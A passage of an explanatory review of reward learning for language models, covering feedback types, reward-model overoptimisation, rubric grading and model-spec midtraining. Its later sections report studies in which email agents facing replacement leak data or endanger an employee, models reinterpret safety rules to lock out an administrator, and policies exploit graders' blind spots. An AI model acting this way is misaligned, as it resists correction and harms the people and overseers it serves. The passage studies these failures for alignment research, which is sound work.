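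A further experiment, repeated ten times, generated 50 grid worlds with the same reward and held back ten. When the teacher chose environments and queries to expose as many differences between rewards as possible, policies trained on the learned reward matched or very nearly matched the best possible policy in the held-back worlds, whatever the type of feedback. The teacher needed an average of 4.9 environments with demonstrations, 6.9 with corrections or comparisons, and 8.9 with emergency stops. Spreading the same number of queries at random gave worse results for every type of feedback.

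When the worlds contained lava, random comparisons did worse than random emergency stops. Two random routes seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons gave no information about the most important part of the reward. The stops, however, tended to come just before the robot entered lava. The summariser's comparisons have the same weakness, because only 50 of the 1,000 pairs set faithfulness against brevity.

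Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested more types of feedback on harder tasks. They simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a whole group of similar situations and actions) and comparisons between two such groups. For each type, they generated about 10,000 items in each of ten environments, mostly simulated walking robots and driving tasks. They then trained a reward model on each type and agents on the learned rewards, and repeated this with five datasets.

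Other types of feedback often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. The two kinds of description generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best on a swimming robot. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the expert, but on the swimming robot and a four-legged robot, all the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. When the researchers added noise, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons deteriorated more than those learned from descriptions.

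Descriptions succeeded partly because the simulation computed each score from the group's true average reward. A real person would find it hard to give 10,000 such scores, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them is a challenge. The same number of items can also take different amounts of effort, since choosing between two clips is much quicker than demonstrating how a robot should walk.

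They also found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. On a humanoid robot, agents performed nearly as well as the expert with rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward, while on the four-legged robot they performed badly with rewards that correlated well. The humanoid result is roughly what we would expect if ambiguity about the reward were harmless.

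In theory, adding a second type of data can't increase ambiguity. However, when Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of reward models trained separately on each type of feedback, the combination matched the best single type in one environment but did no better than the average type in another. Neither they nor Larian and colleagues used real people or language models, so neither study is strong evidence about which type of feedback to collect for a summariser.

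### Limited attention

People can't attend to everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and steers it carefully around a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. A learner that assumes equal care throughout takes the accidental distances for deliberate choices, so the demonstrations mislead it about people even though they are good evidence about laptops.

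To represent this, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own attention value in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢwᵢ(φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B))))

Here φᵢ is the amount of feature i, wᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it in this comparison. If βᵢ is zero, the person chooses as if the feature didn't exist.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person values faithfulness at 3 and brevity at 1. A long faithful summary then beats a short unfaithful one by 2, and the person chooses it 88% of the time if they notice the error. If they miss the error, they see only that the other summary is shorter, and they choose the faithful one 27% of the time. A person who misses half the errors therefore chooses the faithful summary in about 57% of such pairs, and a learner that assumes they notice every error estimates that the faithful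 summary is better by only 0.3. If they miss more than about 62% of the errors, the learner concludes that the short unfaithful summary is better, and more comparisons from the same person would make it more certain of this.

A feature that the person forgot can be hard to tell from one that doesn't matter, because neither has much influence on what they do. To find poorly taught features, Merker and colleagues look at how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and ask a language model which features are irrelevant to the task. They then target later preference questions at the neglected features. Like the conflict tests, their method would miss a feature that nobody had listed.

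### Whether people choose as the model assumes

For tasks with many steps, the standard version of the model assumes that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour collects more reward along the way. Booth, in *On Specification Data*, calls this kind of assumption an inductive bias of the learning method and argues that it fails to capture how people express preferences. Knox and colleagues, including Booth, propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When chance plays no part, the regret of a stretch of behaviour is

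V(start) − (reward collected + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given state.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and a robot is five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If people choose by regret, the same formula predicts that they will prefer the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more plausible. A system that learns with the standard model would have to account for this preference by assigning extra reward to being on the squares near the goal.

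Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between segments of behaviour in a grid world. They found that regret, which measures how far a segment departs from optimal decisions, predicted those preferences better than the sum of the segment's rewards. Rewards learned with the regret model also tended to lead to better policies. The model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in fields they know little about.

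This criticism has little force for the summariser. The two models agree if both options start from the same state, run to completion and involve no chance, and two finished summaries of the same text meet these conditions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that most training of language models on human preferences concerns single responses, where the difference largely disappears. The difference would matter more for an agent that people judge part-way through a long job.

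*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two other violations that do affect single responses. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Different people may also want different things. If half the judges want short summaries and half want long ones, short summaries win half the time, just as they would if nobody cared about length. Pairwise comparisons can't identify the different types of judge, although rankings of three or more responses may. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that when judges differ, the formula also weighs one group's wishes against another's, by a rule the developer may never have consciously chosen.

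More data doesn't remove the error caused by a wrong model. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a related setting, where the learner has to estimate a state it can't observe, and divides the error in the learned reward into parts. The bound on the error from having too few comparisons shrinks as people make more of them, but the part due to the wrong model of the state remains.

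Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose instead of changing the preference model. Showing people the regret or collected reward of each option brought their choices close to the intended model, but this works only if someone already knows the true reward. Training people to apply a particular model also worked well, but in a follow-up on a new task it had no effect for one of the models, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings and not in others. For the summariser, asking "which summary says only what the source supports?" instead of "which is better?" takes almost no effort, and the person can check the answers against a few pairs with known errors.

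## What a reward model keeps and loses

Clearer questions lead to better comparisons, but the summariser usually doesn't learn from the comparisons directly. Developers first use them to train a reward model, a network that scores any output, and then train the summariser to get high scores. The reward model is also a learner with its own inductive biases, so the person's 1,000 comparisons have to be adequate for the reward model, and its scores have to be adequate for the summariser.

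### What drops out at each step

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure for training a language model on human preferences. People choose between outputs, and the reward model learns scores that make those choices likely under the Bradley-Terry model. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its outputs, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

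The comparisons already leave out the person's reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) keeps some of those reasons for one more step by training reward models with people's written critiques. But its reinforcement learning tests don't use the critiques during reinforcement learning itself. A frozen reward model compares responses in pairs, and the critiques can affect the language model only through the results.

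Fitting a score to raters' judgments hides any disagreement between them, because a split vote looks the same as indifference. The score also doesn't include a measure of confidence, so the gap in score between two news summaries like those the raters judged could be the same as the gap between two contract summaries unlike anything in the data.

During reinforcement learning, the summariser gets a single number for each summary. The number could be high because the summary is faithful or because it is short.

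### Optimising a score based on length

Suppose the reward model has learned to score summaries by length alone, giving shorter ones higher scores. Its 95% agreement with the person's comparisons would look excellent. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard reward model agreed with only about 71% of held-out human choices between dialogue responses.

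Suppose that 2.5% of the summariser's outputs are one-sentence summaries that misstate the text by leaving out an exception, and that in all other cases the shorter summary is better. The length score is then wrong only when it compares a misleading one-sentence summary with an ordinary one, which happens in about 5% of random pairs. Best-of-N sampling, a common way to use a reward model, generates N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. With the length score, it returns a misleading summary whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.975^N.

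| Candidates (N) | Chance that the system returns a misleading one-liner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 30 | 53% |
| 100 | 92% |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row. With two or three candidates, choosing the shortest may even help, because the shorter of two ordinary summaries is the better one. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect by making high-scoring outputs more common, until the summariser writes little but one-liners. (Researchers had described this kind of decline by 2022, under the name of reward model overoptimisation.)

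### Small errors and poor policies

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a small average error in the learned reward doesn't guarantee good outputs. They measure this error as the average squared difference between the learned and true rewards over the outputs the language model normally writes. Output quality also depends on coverage, which is how often the model already writes the outputs that a good policy would choose. The coverage coefficient C is higher when coverage is worse. If a good policy always gives one particular response, and the model writes it 1% of the time, C is 100.

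The theorem applies to any method that samples outputs from the model and sees only their scores and probabilities. For every such method there are cases where its expected reward falls short of the good policy's by at least

¼ × √(C × average squared error)

With rewards between 0 and 1, an average squared error of 0.0025 and C = 100, the shortfall is 0.125. If the model writes the good response only once in 400 times, the shortfall is 0.25. Losses this large can occur despite the small average error because a reward model that is wrong by 0.5 on 1% of outputs and exactly right on the rest has an average squared error of only 0.0025.

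This is a worst case, so a typical reward model with the same error may do much better. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a certain point. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the scores of the chosen answers kept rising. They propose a selection method that limits how strongly it can favour outputs the model rarely writes, and its results did not decline this way.

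Experiments confirm that a reward model's accuracy on comparisons does not reliably predict the quality of the final policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the preference labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward when evaluating the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this discrepancy the "proxy gap".

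Reward models that rank pairs about equally well can produce very different policies. On mathematics problems like those in the training data, Yang and colleagues found that a reward model called InfoRM ranked 66.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for a standard one. The starting model answered 66.9% of problems correctly. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the standard reward model answered 67.8% correctly, and the one trained with InfoRM answered 48.0%.

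Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues took a reward that they treated as the true one and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, but the language model improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate ones. Reinforcement learning of this kind relies on differences in score between the outputs the language model is likely to write, and when these are tiny the model has little to learn from. In the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward because it separated the outputs more. This advantage may not last, since with longer training the gains from a learned reward level off sooner, and the language model can start to get worse. Best-of-N isn't affected by how close the scores are because it uses only their order.

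Whether an error in the reward model does harm depends on the policy being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score for an output the policy rarely writes has almost no effect on reinforcement learning. A score that is too low is also usually harmless, unless it goes to the best output, and it can even help. In one simulation, the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre output was much more likely at the start, training got stuck on it for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave it −1, training went straight to the best output. For the summariser, the mediocre output might be an accurate but vague summary.

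The result about rare outputs doesn't cover the length score, because one summary in forty is not rare. It also holds only for a limited training time, and the threshold for counting an output as rare shrinks exponentially as that time increases. The proofs use a simplified policy with a single prompt. When Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with thirteen reward models each, they could predict the best reward model somewhat better by ignoring errors that are harmless under their theory. But the correlation with actual improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

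A reward model can therefore be good enough for one policy but not for another. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models and found that different language models got the largest true improvement from different reward models.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

The same comparisons can also produce reward models that generalise differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two types with the same starting model, data and training objective. An explicit reward model adds a final layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. An implicit one has no such layer. Its score is

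β × ln(π(response) / π_ref(response))

where π is the probability that the trained language model gives the response, π_ref is the probability before training, and β is a constant. A response therefore scores highly if training has made it more likely.

In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked all the original responses correctly. After the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

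This seems to happen because training an implicit model raises the probability of particular words, which can lower the probability of others that would fit in the same place. If the person's preferred summaries contain "the tenant must", an implicit model may learn to score "the lessee has to" lower. An explicit model scores representations, and those of the two phrases are probably close together. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for one-word responses and internal representations that stay fixed during training. In that setting, the implicit model does no better than chance on words that never appeared in training, while the explicit model can succeed if the representations are well organised.

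They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Implicit models picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs of routes, slightly more than explicit models did, but could not produce one themselves.

In tests with six language models trained on general chat comparisons, explicit reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones on responses that had been paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. These results are a reason to choose an explicit model for a summariser that will meet new wording, but they don't settle which type would work better after a move from news to contracts, which changes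 the subject as well.

### Removing an unwanted feature

If a reward model is likely to learn length, developers can try to remove length from the information it uses. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden factors, some intended and some spurious, generate each prompt and response. The developer supplies a measurable stand-in for the spurious factors, such as length. Ng and colleagues prove that a learner can then recover the factors statistically independent of the stand-in, if the spurious factors vary enough with it.

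The independence assumption doesn't hold for the summariser, because the faithful summary in the person's pairs is nearly always the shorter one. The method could therefore discard much of the faithfulness along with the length.

Another theorem in the paper requires several labellers instead of a stand-in. Each labeller's reward must be a weighted sum of the factors that matter to them. Every intended factor must influence all the labellers, and no spurious factor may influence all of them. The intended factors are then the ones they share. This uses the disagreement between labellers that a single score hides. If all the labellers were in a hurry, though, brevity would look like an intended factor. A tampered video that fooled all of them would cause the same problem in the diamond vault.

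The experiments on text used the version with a stand-in. In one, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers during training, then weakened or reversed that link in testing. In the worst test condition, an ordinary reward model ranked 47% of pairs correctly and the debiased one 63%. In another experiment, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the worst results were 31% for the ordinary model and 60% for the debiased one. Random scoring was right 49% of the time in both experiments, so the method prevented the worst failures but did not produce a very accurate reward model.

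Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, works without anyone naming the spurious feature. It divides the model's internal representation into two parts and computes the score from only one of them, the "causal" part. A second predictor predicts the person's choices from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever makes those predictions accurate. A further penalty limits how much information the causal part holds.

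This procedure never refers to the person's intention. A feature that predicts their choices has to go into the causal part, and brevity predicts 95% of them. If faithfulness already explains all 1,000 choices, brevity is redundant and the penalty on information favours dropping it. But brevity may be much easier to represent, in which case the penalty could favour keeping it and treating the fifty conflicts as noise. The method therefore assumes that the most compact explanation of the choices is the intended one, which is another inductive bias.

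The experiments went better than this argument might suggest. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the preferred one about 94% of the time. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase was equally common in both kinds of response. A standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained without the phrase, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. CausalRM's scores also hardly varied with length on mathematics problems, and the policy trained with it correctly answered 74.0% of problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with the standard reward model. These results are encouraging for features that are irrelevant to quality, but a feature such as brevity, which goes with faithfulness in most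 of the data, would be a harder test.

### Why developers still use reward models

The main advantage of a reward model is that it extends a few judgements to many outputs. If a developer trains the summariser on 10,000 texts and has it write eight summaries of each, a single pass requires 80,000 scores. That is too many summaries for people to read, but a reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons can score them all.

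Developers can also test a reward model before optimising anything against it. Wen and colleagues point out that testing only the final policy is expensive and can't show whether a fault came from the reward model or the optimisation. Testing the reward model separately can be informative despite the proxy gap. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model will do in best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. Wen and colleagues found that including more responses to each prompt made a test more predictive.

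It is less clear whether the test should use outputs from the policy, the language model being trained. Razin, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model entirely on responses from an existing dataset. It ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. They found that training with reward models that showed this pattern tended to raise the score without improving the outputs. Wen and colleagues, however, saw no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses.

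A few dozen new cases in which the shorter summary is less faithful would expose the summariser's length score, because it would get every one wrong. A person who hadn't thought of length could instead generate a hundred summaries for each of twenty texts and read only the highest-scoring one for each. With the invented numbers above, about eighteen of those twenty would be misleading one-liners, while twenty summaries picked at random would most likely include none.

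## What rubrics and written principles convey

The person in the summarising example could also state what they want in a sentence: "Prefer the summary that asserts only what the source supports, whatever its length." In 950 of the 1,000 comparisons, the more faithful summary is also the shorter one, so those comparisons can't show which quality the person wants. The sentence makes this clear, and it also applies to contracts, which the comparisons may never have included.

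A rule that a summary should assert only what its source supports doesn't work unless the reader understands it as the person who wrote it meant it. "This is a contract" follows the rule when the source is a contract, but nobody would want it as a summary. The person also expects the summary to be informative and to keep any exception that changes what a clause means. A colleague would assume this without being told, and a current language model probably would too, but then the person is again relying on a learner to supply what the rule leaves out.

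Developers can use written descriptions at two points in training. A grader can score outputs against a written rubric, or the learner can train on documents that explain the principles it should follow.

### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, many of which have no answer that a program could check. Each question had its own rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. A second language model, the grader, compared each answer with the criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the answer met:

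r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here x is the question and y is the answer, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. In another version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, although it doesn't show how the grader weighed the criteria.

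The main tests were HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Compared with a grader that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. A further experiment trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other conversations from it:

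| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Ratings without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Ratings by a grader that saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement came from the reference answers. Showing the grader a reference answer without any rubric raised the score by almost eight points. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat ratings made with a reference answer, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points. Rubrics were most useful when combined with good reference answers, and a model could turn those answers into separate criteria about as well as people could.

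These experiments compared rubrics with a language model's direct ratings, not with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They therefore don't show whether a developer should choose rubrics or such a reward model. GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and the main HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's misreadings would have scored well in both. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing in this respect because multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong.

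Research in 2026 has extended the method. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that got better results by combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions than by using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses subject experts to guide the rubrics. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) builds on the gap between producing a good answer and verifying one. Rubric training depends on that gap, because a grader is useful only if it can recognise good answers that the policy can't yet write reliably.

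### Meeting the criteria without doing the task

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The table applies the rubric for this question to two invented answers. One is a long, mostly sound explanation that ends by recommending 500 milliequivalents, and the other gives only the right dose.

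| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, wrong dose | Right dose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | yes | no |
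| Avoids the pitfall about overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Score** | | **81%** | **36%** |

The dangerous answer scores more than twice as high as the safe one. In a weighted sum, several minor criteria can make up for a failure on the one that matters most, so training may favour long answers that touch on everything. A developer could prevent this exploit by giving no reward to an answer that misses an essential criterion. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums potentially brittle.

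The wording of a criterion can also reverse its effect. In this medical rubric, the pitfall item describes a mistake, which is giving the full dose in an answer that "does not mention the risks". In one of the chemistry rubrics, the pitfall item describes avoiding a mistake, since it says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility. A grader that takes the words literally will reward the medical mistake if meeting a pitfall item adds to the score, and will penalise a correct chemistry answer if it subtracts. A sensible grader would probably understand both items from their titles, but it would have to correct the rubric's wording to do so.

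Pitfall items should be the most direct way to exclude unintended solutions, but the result was 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing useful pitfalls requires anticipating the learner's most common or serious failures, and that the model writing the rubrics was poor at this. Conflict tests on the learner could supply better pitfalls. For example, if the tests showed that a summariser tends to drop exceptions, the person could make that a pitfall.

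### When the grader misses the error

Suppose the summariser's rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to "asserts only what the source supports" and 0.3 to "is under 60 words". A long faithful summary scores 1.0/1.3, or 0.77. A short summary that misstates an obligation by leaving out an exception scores 0.23 if the grader notices the error and 1 if it doesn't. The misleading summary scores higher on average if the grader notices fewer than 30% of such errors.

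Overall accuracy may not reveal this. A grader might catch 95% of invented names and dates but only 10% of missing exceptions, and still do well on a test set in which most errors are invented facts. A short summary with a missing exception would still score 0.92 on average, so reinforcement learning would push the summariser towards the error that the grader usually misses. Deleting the length criterion would remove the incentive to make that error but would do little to discourage it, because the faithful summary would score 1 and the misleading one 0.9.

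The word "faithful" in the rubric rules out "prefer short" only as far as the grader can recognise unfaithfulness. If the grader can't, the rubric rewards whatever the grader judges faithful, much as the reporter in the diamond vault might learn to say what a person would believe.

A more specific rubric makes the grader's job easier. For a particular lease, the person could write "states that the landlord pays for structural repairs". The grader then only has to look for that statement, because the person has already found the exception. This may partly explain why rubrics written for each question did better in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "contains correct information". Rubrics also helped graders of every size pick the better of two answers, and helped the smallest most. But someone has to read each lease carefully enough to write the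 criterion, and if a language model does it, the rubric will lack any exception the model overlooks.

### Training on documents about the principles

Some AI developers describe how their models should behave in a long document, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution. They normally then fine-tune the model on conversations that show the intended behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They train the model on varied artificial documents that discuss the specification, so that it has already learned the principles and the reasons for them when it sees the conversations.

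Li and colleagues' simplest experiment uses opinions about cheese. The fine-tuning data express preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that fit someone who values affordability and someone who values American culture equally well, and also fit someone who just likes those cheeses. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data.

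The two models learned different values. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers to questions about economic and cultural policy. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese preferences generalised less well. The cheese data left several explanations with equal weight, and the documents increased the weight of one.

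The more practical experiment tests whether agents do harm to protect themselves. The model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may soon be replaced. It can try to prevent this through actions such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations with a single reply, so the tests were out-of-distribution. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

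| Model | No alignment training | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The numbers are average rates of harmful behaviour. The middle column shows a strong baseline modelled on deliberative alignment, where the training conversations include the model's reasoning about the specification. Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result.

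The advantage shrank as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. When examples were few, training on the documents let Qwen2.5 reach a given level of performance with about a fortieth as many examples, and Qwen3 with about a tenth as many when the examples included reasoning. With the most data, Qwen3 almost never behaved harmfully, whether or not it had trained on the documents. The documents may therefore add little when there is a lot of fine-tuning data, or the test may have become too easy to show a difference. Each data point came from only one training run.

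### Rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues tested three ways of writing principles, using specifications that shared the same five rules. One specification gave only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Each specification came with the same amount of training data.

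Both additions reduced harmful behaviour in the agent tests. They also reduced "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A rule stated without its purpose can be interpreted in several ways. An agent could treat "protect confidential data" as a reason not to leak a file, or as an excuse to lock out the administrator who is about to replace the agent. An explanation can exclude many interpretations that nobody listed, whereas a subrule excludes only one. For the summariser, "keep exceptions, because a reader may act on the summary without opening the contract" also implies that deadlines and penalties matter. However, the results show a clear advantage for explanations over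 subrules only on policy misuse, in two models of the same family. Explanations and subrules both helped with harmful behaviour overall, so listing the important cases is still useful when they are known.

### Independent tests of midtraining

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, re-evaluated the models that Li and colleagues had released. The rates of harmful behaviour were 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, close to the original 5% and 7%. The cheese experiment was less reliable. Documents that praise American culture might make a model more pro-American by themselves, without changing what it learns from the cheese data. Baines and colleagues therefore looked for an effect of the combination beyond the two separate effects:

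T(both) − T(cheese data only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

Here T is how strongly a model expresses the value. Testing both values in six models gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no significant effect. On Llama, the family used in the original experiment, the effect appeared for American culture but not for affordability. Each result came from one seed, so chance may account for some of the inconsistency.

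In another test, built for the study, a model assigns crews to trading ships. It can follow a charter with rules about qualifications and fair turns, or choose the cheapest crew. One model was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then saw 8,192 demonstrations in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

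When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter much less often, only 13% of the time. In ordinary conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

This is less surprising than the small number of demonstrations might suggest, because "choose the cheapest crew" fitted all 8,192 of them and "follow the charter" fitted only 98%. The summariser's hurried judge created the same problem by choosing the shorter summary in every conflict. Documents can lead a model to one of several explanations that fit equally well, but here they couldn't lead it to one that fitted worse. In Li and colleagues' agent tests, documents did give some protection against bad demonstrations.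 With 2% of the fine-tuning data reversed, Qwen2.5 behaved harmfully 31% of the time after training on the documents and 65% without them.

Another experiment by Baines and colleagues bears more directly on whether principles can cover cases that no demonstration shows. Their charter had seven clauses, but the fine-tuning demonstrations required only five of them. The documents raised the largest model's rate of following the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gain was smaller still when the documents described those two clauses without giving worked examples. So if every demonstration for the summariser was a news summary, a principle about exceptions might carry over only partly to contracts.

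The charter documents also had less effect when Baines and colleagues taught the task with reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. They changed the model's choices by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after demonstrations. In a version where the model reasoned before answering, its reasoning often included ideas from the charter, sometimes quoted word for word, but it still chose the cheapest crew.

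Two other studies found that the effect of documents faded. One of them, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), describes a model similar to o4-mini that trained on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AI systems behave well. After further training in reasoning, it behaved no differently in agent tests from a model trained without the scenarios. Unlike in Li and colleagues' study, the documents did not discuss a specification and no alignment fine-tuning followed them.

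Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used documents to teach a model compassion towards animals. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated fine-tuning. (The comparison also favoured the documents, which supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant training text, against 0.19 million in the questions and answers.)

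Reinforcement learning can teach good behaviour directly. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI used it to train models on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits, and that the models' behaviour also improved outside the training domains.

### Demonstrations that show the reasons

Written principles can also improve demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of conversations and compared how often each resulting model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Most of the sets used dilemmas similar to those in the test, which can make the test less informative.

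| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with good reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about the same |

Every conversation in the second row showed the assistant refusing to do something harmful, but the improvement was small. Refusing leaves the reason open. The assistant may have judged the harmful option to be wrong, or may simply have been busy with its assigned task and ignored it. To get better examples, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote its answers, then removed those instructions before training. The new answers took the same kind of action but more often discussed why the alternative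 was wrong. (This reasoning was part of the visible answer, not a hidden chain of thought.)

In the advice data, a user rather than the AI faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant only gives advice. Training on three million tokens of this data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas more like those in the test.

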